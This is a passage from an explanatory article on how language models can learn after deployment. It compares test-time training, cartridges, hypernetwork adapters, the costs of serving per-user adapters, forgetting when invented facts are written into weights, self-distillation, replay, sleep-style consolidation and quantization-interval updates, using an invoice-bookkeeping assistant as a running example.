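| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

The online version is closer to real use, but its gains are much smaller in three of the four subjects and almost zero in medicine. The scoring is also a weakness, because a model that has read thousands of medical questions may match the wording of the reference answers more closely without knowing any more medicine. On the GSM8K maths problems, offline TLM raised the same model's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.7%, which is harder to attribute to wording.

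In the invoice case, TLM could adapt the assistant to a supplier's layout and abbreviations, but it couldn't teach the freight rule from the invoices alone, because they don't show how the firm wants freight entered.

Fine-tuning at test time can also fail on long inputs. In 2025, *Exploring The Effectiveness of Test Time Learning In LLMs for Long Contexts* tested training without labels on RULER, a benchmark with tasks such as finding a stated fact in a long text. The updates reliably improved results on short contexts, but between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens the gains stalled or the results got worse than without training. The models largely kept their ability on three standard language tasks, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the result.

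The study attributes the problem to the assumption that all tokens contribute equally. If the answer depends on 300 tokens, they make up 15% of a 2,000-token prompt but less than 1% of a 32,000-token prompt, where almost all of the training goes into predicting filler. The study proposes estimating how relevant each token is and weighting its loss accordingly. This restored performance on longer, noisier contexts but made the model less stable.

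The remedy suits a model that already has the question. It would be harder to use for Monday's session, because the software would have to guess which parts of the session the assistant will need on Friday.

### Training the starting weights

TLM changes the weights of a model that was trained to work with fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues instead train a model from the start to work with changing weights, using a method they call end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E).

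The inner loop runs while the model reads. It divides the text into batches of about 1,000 tokens and takes one step of gradient descent after each:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η ∇*L*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ₋₁),

where *L*ᵢ is the average next-token loss on batch *i*. This is ordinary pretraining, continued on whatever text the user has supplied.

The outer loop runs before release and chooses the starting weights *W*₀. It treats each training text as if a user had just supplied it, carries out the inner updates, and minimises

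(1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ₋₁),

where *N* is the number of batches. The model predicts each batch with weights that have learned from the earlier batches but not from this one, so the loss is low only if those updates helped. Ordinary training would minimise the average of *L*ᵢ(*W*₀), as though the weights were never going to change. Because *W*ᵢ₋₁ depends on *W*₀ through all the updates in between, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients.

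In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues tested how much the outer loop contributes by removing attention from a transformer, so that it could remember earlier tokens only through weight updates. Updating at test time barely improved its predictions when it started from ordinary weights, but with starting weights from the outer loop it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention. If the same holds for large models, the naive fine-tuning that researchers warned Patel about may fail partly because the model hasn't been prepared for it.

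The full-size version keeps attention but limits it to the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can use anything older only through what its weights have stored. The updates change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of these has a second, fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Reading 128,000 tokens takes about 128 updates.

The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. Its average loss was slightly lower than that of a transformer with full attention, and this advantage stayed the same from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs that use a similar amount of computation per token, did worse relative to full attention as the text grew longer. TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an Nvidia H100 chip, because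 its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

However, most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss comes from early tokens, and some of it appears before the first update, so the lower loss isn't a sign of better memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can be specialized for predicting the text immediately ahead, since later updates will prepare the model for the rest. Near the end of a long text, TTT-E2E and full attention predict about equally well, which is still a strong result because TTT-E2E uses a constant amount of computation per token.

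The model's recall of details is much worse. In one test, researchers hid a passkey in irrelevant text and asked the model for it at the end. The last column is a calculation of how much of the text still lies within the attention window.

| Length of text | Full attention finds the key | TTT-E2E finds the key | Share of text in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
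| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6% |

TTT-E2E seems to find the passkey only when it is still in the window, and a model with the same window and no weight updates scored about the same. The updates evidently retain a text's subject and style, which help predict the next token, but lose isolated facts. An assistant built this way might get better at a supplier's correspondence over a long session and still forget a cost code it read 20,000 tokens earlier. The test is hard because the passkey is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the model might retain a code that came up repeatedly.

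The outer loop also made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer at a context length of 8,000 tokens, where most pretraining takes place. Tandon and colleagues think developers could start from an existing model and add the outer loop near the end of training, but they left this for later work.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do start from existing models. Each feed-forward layer in a modern transformer has three matrices, and their method changes only the last one, the down-projection, which feeds the layer's result back into the rest of the network. After each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the update is

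*W* ← *W* + η *V*ᵀ*Z*.

*Z* contains the layer's internal activations for the tokens in the chunk, and *V* contains targets computed from the tokens that come next. The update stores associations between them. If a supplier's name is followed by the cost code 4410, similar activations later in the text will make the model more likely to predict 4410. Earlier methods of this kind usually computed the target from the current token, which only trains the layer to reproduce that token.

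Because this update is a simple sum, a chip can compute the contributions of many chunks in parallel. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens with the updates switched on, and trained a second copy the same way without them. On RULER, the copy with updates scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for the copy without them. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 77.0% and 74.8%. At 4,000 tokens, the copy with updates scored half a point lower. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B also improved, by two to three points at 64,000 tokens.

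These gains are modest but grow with length, whereas those in the 2025 study disappeared. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One plausible reason is that Feng and colleagues trained their models to use the updates. Another is that they kept full attention, so the updates didn't have to store every detail.

### Turning documents into reusable parts

An accounts office that consults the same policy manual every day would waste computation by processing it again in each session. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace the manual with a small key-value cache, called a cartridge, which they train once while leaving the model's weights unchanged. An ordinary cache has entries for every token of the manual, while a cartridge has a fixed number, such as 2,048. These entries start as the cache for the manual's opening tokens, and gradient descent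 then adjusts them. A cartridge is a trained context, though making one takes the same kind of training as making an adapter.

The results depended heavily on the choice of training text. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge to predict the document itself, the model could recite the document almost perfectly using 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but it answered other kinds of questions about it poorly. A model trained on Monday's transcript could likewise learn to recite it but answer other questions about it poorly.

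Their solution, self-study, has the model read a piece of the document and hold a short conversation with itself about it. Five types of instruction prompt it to ask factual questions, summarise, restructure the material, suggest uses for it or write something creative. The cartridge then learns by self-distillation from a teacher that has the piece of text in its context to a student that has only the cartridge.

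On long-document benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the document in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average and letting a server produce up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Self-study also worked on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with little written material, although Llama-8B's context holds only about 128,000 tokens. The model translated better with the resulting cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context.

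Separately trained cartridges can be combined without further training. When the researchers joined the cartridges for two companies' annual reports, the model answered questions that required both. The main drawback is training time. A cartridge that worked as well as the full context took about 30 minutes to train on eight H100 chips, which is reasonable for a manual but far too long for a single remark by the accounts manager.

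*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids training for each new document by using a second network, called a hypernetwork, that in effect predicts the result of fine-tuning. The hypernetwork takes the activations that the document produces in the main model and generates a LoRA adapter in a single pass. It is trained beforehand, on about 3.2 million passages, to generate adapters that make the model answer questions as it would with the passage in its context.

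The researchers tested Doc-to-LoRA on Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts, the adapted model reached 86% of the score it got with the documents in context. Generating the adapter took about 0.2 seconds. Ordinary self-distillation with 25 practice questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 75%. On two other long-document benchmarks, MultiFieldQA and QASPER, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half of the in-context score.

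Doc-to-LoRA did much better than TTT-E2E at finding hidden details, but Charakorn and colleagues had trained a version specifically for the test, which was to store a four-digit number hidden in filler. Its training texts had at most 256 tokens, but the model it adapted could recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. Weights can hold an isolated detail if the training rewards storing it, but a developer would have to know in advance what kind of detail to reward.

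The adapters can also worsen the model's answers to questions unrelated to the document. When the researchers made one from an unrelated book chapter, the model's score on general factual questions fell from 0.175 to 0.126. With an adapter made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", it fell from 0.201 to 0.096. They suspect that the hypernetwork produces adapters suited only to questions about the document, because its training included no unrelated ones. The firm would need to switch off one client's adapter before working on another client's invoices.

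Eyuboglu and colleagues found similar interference when they stored documents in LoRA adapters. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a 0.96-gigabyte cartridge, which stores documents in cache entries instead, accuracy was 54.3%. The difference may arise because an adapter changes how the model processes every token, whereas the model's attention can largely ignore cache entries irrelevant to the question. This result counts in favour of keeping documents outside the weights.

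In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (October 2026) applied the hypernetwork idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They trained most of the hypernetwork on small models, then fitted thin input and output layers for the large one. A developer could reuse the part trained on small models when a new model comes out, which would remove one advantage that notes have over adapters.

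With an adapter for a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% without it. The test gave the model the correct preceding text at every step. If errors were independent, the chance of getting twenty tokens in a row right would be about 4%. More importantly, the test measures how well the model reproduces the document, and a model can reproduce a document without being able to use it, as the results with the first cartridges showed. Devine and colleagues expect the adapters to help most when the document also stays in the context, where the model can check details.

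### What is left on Friday

Most of these methods divide a model's weights into those that change in use and those that don't. *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, replaces this division with a range of update speeds. It describes a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own stream of information and update rate. Even the optimiser that trains the network counts as a memory, since it compresses past gradients.

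Google's Hope model puts this into practice by combining a self-modifying version of Titans, an earlier design that learns as it reads, with a "continuum memory system", whose blocks of weights update at different rates. For example, one block might update every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand, and a third every ten million. The fastest could adapt to today's supplier, while the slowest would change gradually over months of invoices. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope improves continual learning and reasoning over long contexts while remaining competitive as a general model.

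Forgetting still occurs in Hope. *Nested Learning* treats it as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity must lose some information to store more. Updating parts of the network at different speeds gives the designer some control over what is forgotten first.

| Method | What changes | When it resets | What can survive to the next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a puzzle's examples | The model's weights | After each puzzle | Nothing |
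| TLM | A LoRA adapter | At the start of each new set of questions | The adapter, if someone saves it |
| TTT-E2E | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network | With each new text | Nothing |
| In-Place TTT | Down-projection matrices | At the end of each document | Nothing |
| Cartridges | A trained key-value cache | Never, though a revised document needs a new one | The cartridge |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An adapter written by a second network | When the software removes it | The adapter |
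| Hope | Blocks of weights with different update rates | Depends on how the provider runs it | The slower blocks, if the provider saves them |

TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT come closest to learning continuously, but at the end both discard what the model has learned. Feng and colleagues reset the weights so that one document can't influence the next. The firm would want Monday's session to influence Friday's, but the provider must keep one client's prices out of another client's ledger.

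A provider could save the changed weights and load them again on Friday. Tandon and colleagues cite some support for this from outside language, an experiment in which a robot that learned from its video stream improved much more when nobody reset it. But their outer loop prepares a model for about 128 updates on a single text. A week of invoices could require thousands of updates on unrelated documents, and starting weights that work well for 128 steps may drift badly after 5,000.

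Even if such a model stayed stable, its memory would be more like an endless context than like experience of the job. It could take in every invoice and email without slowing down, which would be useful. But these methods mostly learn to predict or reproduce text, and getting better at tasks specific to the firm probably requires practice on them and some signal of success. A laboratory could therefore release a product with a very long memory and call it continual learning, even if the assistant handled unusual invoices no better in its third month than in its first week.

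### Serving a different model to each user

Private weights are inefficient to serve because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. If 64 users share Qwen3-8B, the chip reads 16.4 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for each user. If every user had a private copy, it would have to read about 1,050 gigabytes to produce the same 64 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold only four copies.

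With adapters, the chip can compute the shared and private parts separately. For an input *x*, a layer with weights *W* and an adapter *BA* computes

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

The chip computes *Wx* for all 64 users with one reading of *W*, then adds each user's small correction.

An adapter of rank *r* on a matrix with *m* inputs and *n* outputs contains *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has seven large matrices, and at rank 32 their adapters have the following sizes.

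| Matrices in each layer | Inputs plus outputs of each | Numbers in the adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 4,096 + 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Key and value (2) | 4,096 + 1,024 | 327,680 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 4,096 + 12,288 | 1,572,864 |
| All seven | | 2,424,832 |

Across all 36 layers, the adapter has 87.3 million parameters, which take up 175 megabytes at 2 bytes each, about 1% of the model's size. The key-value cache for 1,184 tokens of context uses the same amount of memory, so a provider with enough memory to hold the cache of a two-page prompt for each user could hold an adapter for each user too.

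For 64 users with an adapter each, the chip reads 16.4 gigabytes of shared weights and 11.2 gigabytes of adapters. That is 38 times less than if each user had a private copy of the model, but 1.7 times as much as with no adapters. The extra data grows with the number of users, and at 94 users the adapters together are as large as the model. Smaller adapters greatly reduce it. Doc-to-LoRA uses rank 8 and changes only the down-projections, which on Qwen3-8B would take 9.4 megabytes per user, or 0.6 gigabytes for all 64.

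Methods that change whole matrices need more memory. One down-projection in Qwen3-8B contains 50 million numbers, or 101 megabytes, so changing two of them would take more memory per user than the entire rank-32 adapter. If In-Place TTT changed all 36, each user would need 3.6 gigabytes. That is much less than the 14.7 gigabytes that a 100,000-token context occupies, but In-Place TTT has to store the context as well. TTT-E2E can drop the older part of the cache, so its private weights are easier to justify in a long session than in a short one.

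Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that servers already manage a separate cache for every user, so they can load a cartridge as if it were a stored prompt. Serving many different adapters efficiently, by contrast, requires special software.

With savings this large, the first widely sold products that learn by updating their weights will probably use adapters or something equally small. Few of the proposed methods clearly need to change every weight, and many that currently do so would probably work almost as well with an adapter. The Thinking Machines experiments support this for reinforcement learning, where small adapters learned as much as full fine-tuning. The MMLU results suggest it may not hold for storing large amounts of text.

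A customer with enough traffic to fill whole batches could still have a fully private model. For example, hundreds of agents working on the same problem could share one set of weights that changed as they worked.

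## Writing new knowledge into weights and keeping it

An adapter for each client takes little storage, but after a month of corrections, the software may have written twenty lessons into the same weights. The assistant must still book freight the way the manager explained on the first Monday. Most test-time fine-tuning methods avoid this problem because they reset the weights before lessons accumulate.

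In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. The most obvious kind of training did very badly, and the other kinds had mixed results.

### Twenty facts, one after another

The researchers taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the model's weights before training on the next. One fact was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when its temperature falls below −10 °C. No model can have read this before, and it contradicts how metals behave. Before training, the model answered only 4% of the questions about such facts correctly.

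The questions came in five types, and none of them appeared in the training text.

| Type | Question about the metal | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
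| Counterfactual | How does it respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for, while lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. If the model answers the question about the vessel by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. A large gap between the two scores means the model can recite facts but can't use them.

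O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training text. Repeated-statement training repeats the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a small scenario in which the fact has a consequence, and a contrast with the ordinary rule. After training on a single fact, the gap between lenient and strict accuracy was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and only 3 to 4 points with varied examples. The results were much the same with Qwen3-8B and with full fine-tuning of the smaller model.

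Training on the same sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve results on the application, composition and counterfactual questions. But when the researchers trained on 24 different recall and rewording prompts, with no worked applications, the gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the model was not just repeating conclusions it had seen in training. The first cartridges, trained on a document's own text, failed in a similar way to the model trained on the repeated sentence.

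The difference was much larger after all twenty facts had been added. The table shows strict accuracy on the first nineteen, excluding the counterfactual questions.

| Training used for every fact | Accuracy on facts 1–19 after fact 20 |
|---|---|
| SFT on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
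| SFT on varied examples | 46% |

A second set of invented facts gave 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

In the three distillation methods, the teacher is the model before it was trained on the current fact, with that fact in its prompt. The teacher generates the answers beforehand in off-policy distillation, while the student generates them in the on-policy versions. Forward KL gives more weight to disagreements on tokens the teacher considers likely, and reverse KL to those the student considers likely. The on-policy versions retained at least twice as much as the off-policy one, but all three methods retained far less than SFT on varied examples.

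Part of SFT's advantage in that last comparison may come from better answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the example answers for SFT, while distillation used only the prompts, and a model with 4 billion weights generated the answers itself.

The original model scores 91% with the fact in its prompt, which is the natural upper limit, but this figure uses lenient grading and can't be compared with the strict 46%. The application and composition questions allow a fairer comparison. Under strict grading, the original model answered 83.3% of them correctly with an unfamiliar invented fact in its prompt, while the model that had learned twenty facts from varied examples answered 45.6% correctly from its weights. The two figures come from different facts, but the difference is large, and for a lesson that fits in one sentence, a note in the prompt still does much better than any of these weight updates.

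### What later lessons do to earlier ones

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a fact lasts longer if the model learns it well in the first place. They wrote one fact into the model, then ten more, and varied the training text separately for the first fact and for the later ten. They repeated the experiment with 24 different starting facts.

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
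|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Better training for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points on average, while better training for the first fact made no clear difference to whether it lasted. So the firm could not protect Monday's lesson by teaching it thoroughly if the software then trained on Tuesday's lesson by repeating one sentence.

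The wrong answers suggest why. In 54 cases the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and then failed every question about it. Of its 327 wrong answers in these cases, 68.8% contained something from a fact it had learned later. For example, it might answer a question about Zorvathine by describing a different invention. Training on one sentence probably teaches the model to produce that sentence whatever the question, whereas training on 24 different texts ties the new answer more closely to its subject.

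The old fact had not disappeared entirely. The researchers also tracked the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact, and in the same 54 cases, a median of 69% of the increase from the original training remained. If training had raised the log-probability from −40 to −20, for example, it would have fallen back only to about −26. O'Neill and colleagues cite other work with similar findings. Kotha and colleagues (2024) found that lost abilities return when a prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a model training on a sequence of documents can recover its performance on one of them before it sees that document again. At least some forgetting is therefore temporary or depends on the prompt.

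This evidence is indirect and rests on one statement per fact. O'Neill and colleagues don't show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers. Training may also have raised the probability of short statements of strange facts in general, including ones the model had never learned. The firm needs the correct ledger entry, so a slightly higher probability for the freight rule doesn't help if the assistant doesn't apply it.

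Learning the invented facts also made the model worse at other tasks. With varied examples, the best of the methods, average accuracy on 100 ordinary questions about maths, general knowledge and following a required format fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. The changed model could still use information in its prompt fairly well, and answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions correctly when the researchers put the learned facts there. But few firms would accept an assistant that could apply about half of the twenty rules it had learned and scored 19 points lower on ordinary questions.

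The experiment is probably harsher than real use in one respect. Unlike the freight rule, most of the facts contradict what the model has already learned, and fine-tuning is known to behave differently on such facts. The models are also small, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the long sequences mainly used the smaller one.

### Moving the model less

Varied examples may have helped partly because they changed the model less. O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the updates, and 24 steps on one sentence repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, which changes them more than 24 steps on different texts.

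This would fit an earlier paper, *RL's Razor* (2025), in which Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported that a model forgets more the further training moves its outputs on the new task. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The distance matters because a task usually has many correct solutions, some much further from the original model than others.

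Suppose the invoice assistant currently enters freight with the goods 90% of the time and separately 10% of the time. Training could raise the separate entry to 90%. The divergence is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.8 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Training could also teach the assistant to word the separate entry exactly as the manager does, and the assistant might have given that wording a probability of one in a million. Raising it to 90% moves the model by about 12 nats, although the entry is no more correct. Reinforcement learning, which builds on answers the model already gives, tends to find the nearer solution. SFT on the manager's own entries goes straight to the further one.

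Reinforcement learning needs a reward, however, and the firm has only the manager's example. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, is designed to teach a model from such examples while keeping it close to the original. As in SDPO, the student first answers a request without help, and the teacher rescores that answer token by token. But the teacher's context contains an expert's answer instead of feedback, and an instruction to write its own response. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student writes its next answer with the updated weights, while the teacher's weights change more slowly, as a moving average of the student's.

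The method can only work if the teacher gives good answers and stays close to the original model. The researchers checked both on a test in which the model must choose the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the cases alone and 100% with a demonstration. The 100% is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the answer, but the researchers also read fifty of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found them all valid. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

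One test of learning new knowledge used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in pretraining. The test included indirect questions that did not name a disaster, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
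| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

These are among the best results for putting facts into weights. Training on the articles themselves scored poorly, which matches what researchers had told Patel about fine-tuning on everything a model reads.

SDFT beat SFT here, while on-policy distillation lost to SFT in the experiment with the twenty facts. Several differences could explain this. SDFT training covered all the articles in one run, so no later training could interfere. The earthquake reports also fit what a model already knows, unlike a metal that melts in the cold. Model size matters too, because the teacher has to make good use of the text it is given. On science questions, SDFT did 3.3 points worse than SFT with a model of 3 billion weights, 4.0 points better with 7 billion and 6.9 points better with 14 billion. The two methods may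 be about equal at 4 billion weights, though O'Neill and colleagues used a newer family of models.

The model also lost much less of its general ability with SDFT than with SFT, both after learning a single skill and when learning three in sequence. SDFT has another advantage for the firm, whose corrected ledger entries show the right result but not the reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers that also lacked reasoning. SFT shortened the model's reasoning and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT kept most of the reasoning's length and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

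SDFT takes about four times as long to train as SFT, because the student has to write a new answer for each example. Students also pick up odd habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there is no text. And SDFT had trouble teaching a model behaviour very unlike its own, such as reasoning step by step when it normally answers at once. This is to be expected, because SDFT works by staying close to the original model, so it suits the freight rule better than a new way of working.

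### Rehearsing old material

Staying close to the original model reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. According to IBM, researchers generally group the remedies into replaying earlier data, limiting changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new skills. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known way of limiting changes. It slows updates to weights that earlier tasks depend on. O'Neill and colleagues tried a related penalty that makes each new adapter respond to different input directions than earlier adapters do. Accuracy on the application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to mean much. The adapters hardly overlapped to begin with, so the penalty had little overlap to remove.

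Replay has a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues mixed a sample of earlier material into each new round of training, the model retained 84.8% of its first task after five later updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. They also wrote 3,000 facts into a model in sequence. With replay, it recalled 31.0% of them at the end, about half the 61.2% recalled by a model trained on all 3,000 at once.

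The firm can save its own corrections for replay, but it can't save the pretraining text the model learned arithmetic and English from, because it never had that text. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, use the model to generate a substitute. A frozen copy from before the update generates questions and answers for a few kinds of task, and the researchers mix these with the new training data. They then test the updated model on tasks that weren't included in the replay.

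In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to judge an author's stance in Chinese text. Without replay, its average accuracy on four unrelated tests fell by 4.3 points. Replaying one old task hardly helped, but replaying four kinds of material the model had written itself left average accuracy 1.1 points higher than before training, about the same as replaying real examples. The model learned the new task equally well in every case.

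The study also shows that average accuracy can hide forgetting. After a short update on medical exam questions, average accuracy on four unrelated tests had risen by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of all answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. The researchers therefore measure retention, the share of previously correct answers that are still correct. After a larger medical update with self-written replay, retention on unrelated tests was 88.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 93.3% for one with 1.7 billion and 96.0% for one with 4 billion.

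Even 96% retention per update can add up to a large loss in a model that keeps learning. If each of twenty updates retained 96% of the earlier answers and the losses were independent, about 44% (0.96²⁰) would remain. Real losses are unlikely to be independent, since the model probably loses its least secure answers first, and some lost answers come back. Retention after one update is therefore not a reliable forecast of retention after fifty.

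Replay also leaves room for fewer new examples when the training budget is fixed. With a budget of 256 examples, using 59 for replay reduced the largest drop in score on an unrelated test from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but it also reduced the gain on the medical questions from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, may be an easier remedy for forgetting. When Qwen3-1.7B learned the stance task at the lowest of five rates, it gained 12.0 points on the new task and retained 97.0% of its earlier answers on unrelated tests. At a rate a hundred times as high, it retained 32.9% and got worse even at the new task. Some of the severe forgetting that has been reported may therefore result more from the training settings than from limits on what weights can hold.

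### Sleep

The method in Google Research's *The sleep framework* adds capacity so that new knowledge doesn't have to overwrite the old. It builds on Google's Hope model, whose fast-updating blocks lose some of what they hold with each update. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

When a fast block is due for an update, the software computes the update without applying it yet. It then unlocks a small set of spare weights, called an expert, in the next slower block. The model as it was before the update serves as the teacher for a student, which is the model with both the update and the new expert. Training changes only the expert, until the student predicts much the same text as the teacher. This stores in the slower block what the fast block was about to lose. Finally, the software applies the update and clears any experts that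 the fast block had received from faster ones, which frees them for reuse. If one block updates every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand, the slower block receives ten new experts before its own update.

The training uses only text that the model writes itself. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained only to match the teacher's probabilities stored the knowledge without learning to use it. They therefore added a reinforcement learning step that gives the student the opening of a text by the teacher and rewards it for a continuation close to the teacher's in meaning and wording.

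In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has just learned. A randomly chosen expert is switched on during this stage to bring in unrelated knowledge. Separate copies of the model each train on one piece of the material, and the model earns a reward when a copy improves. Behrouz and colleagues adapted this from SEAL, a self-editing system that is prone to forgetting when it updates repeatedly.

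In one test, models learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining data. The version with three levels of consolidation did almost as well on both as when it learned each language separately. The performance of a model that relied on its context dropped nearly to its starting level, and SFT and cartridges each did even worse on at least one of the languages.

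In another test, models answered questions about 200 encyclopaedia passages without being able to consult them. The original model answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning on the passages raised this only to 32.0%. With the full sleep method the model scored 46.2%, but without dreaming it scored 36.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the practice material generated by dreaming. This agrees with the experiments on invented facts, in which models learned a fact better from many different texts about it than from the original sentence.

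The model trained on all 200 passages in one run, so this result doesn't show how many separate lessons it could learn one after another. A sequence of two languages is also short. The slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to. The software only unlocks spare weights that exist from the start, so after enough sleep they would presumably run out, and the designer would have to choose between forgetting and a larger model. A good test of the method would be to write in twenty invented facts one at a time, with a sleep after each.

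### Testing a model that has changed

Even when an update preserves every behavior that was tested, nobody has evaluated the rest of the new model's behavior. Liu and colleagues' In-Cell Learning is the most thorough attempt to limit this problem, and it relies on a detail of how developers compress models.

A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, together with a scale that a group of weights shares. Many different values therefore round to the same code. Suppose the code for 0.10 covers everything between 0.05 and 0.15. The compressed model uses 0.10, but it could use 0.07 or 0.13 and the file would still contain the same code. In-Cell Learning writes new knowledge into this interval. For a stored value *ŵ*, the model in use has the weight

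*ŵ* + *M* tanh(*su*),

where training sets *u*, *s* is a fixed multiplier and *M* is no larger than the distance to the nearer edge of the interval, here 0.05. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can move the weight out of its interval. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model exactly.

These intervals leave a surprising amount of room. On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the method stored 83–99% of a collection of real facts. Each update uses up some of that room, and eventually the operator has to round the changed weights to new codes, which creates a new file with fresh intervals. Liu and colleagues treat this file as a new major version that needs its own declaration and tests.

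They ran six tasks in sequence on a model with 8 billion weights, replaying earlier material throughout and issuing a new version after every second task. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But its recall of a task immediately after learning it fell from 76% for the first task to 38% for the last. This decline is the loss of plasticity that Sutton's continual backprop is meant to prevent. Over a full cycle, scores on three standard benchmarks of general ability also fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on a fourth, HellaSwag, fell by 13.7.

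Liu and colleagues argue in eight steps that a released file can keep learning. They prove one step, support six with measurements and mark the last as open. So far they have written only factual knowledge into the intervals. They describe changing how a model behaves, or letting it keep improving itself, as future possibilities. They also leave open whether a model that has learned a programming library this way can use it to write programs that run.

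The unchanged file would mainly let the firm undo an update, but somebody would still have to test the file and the update together. The simplest check is to save a set of old invoices that the assistant entered correctly, run them again after each update, and count the ones it now gets wrong instead of comparing averages. If an update has broken 1% of cases, a set of 300 invoices has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

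Rare failures take many more tests to find. A provider needs about 30,000 tests to have the same chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. With 10,000 clients and a separate weekly update for each, that comes to 300 million tests a week. Providers will probably start with narrow jobs such as bookkeeping, where a mistake does little harm and somebody notices it at month-end.

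## Would reinforcement learning teach a model to fine-tune itself?

In most experiments on writing knowledge into weights, a researcher decides what the model trains on and when. Patel proposes leaving both decisions to the model and using outer-loop reinforcement learning to teach it to make them well. Researchers have had some success training models to write their own training material. Deciding when to train is harder to reward, and few people have worked on it.

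### The two loops

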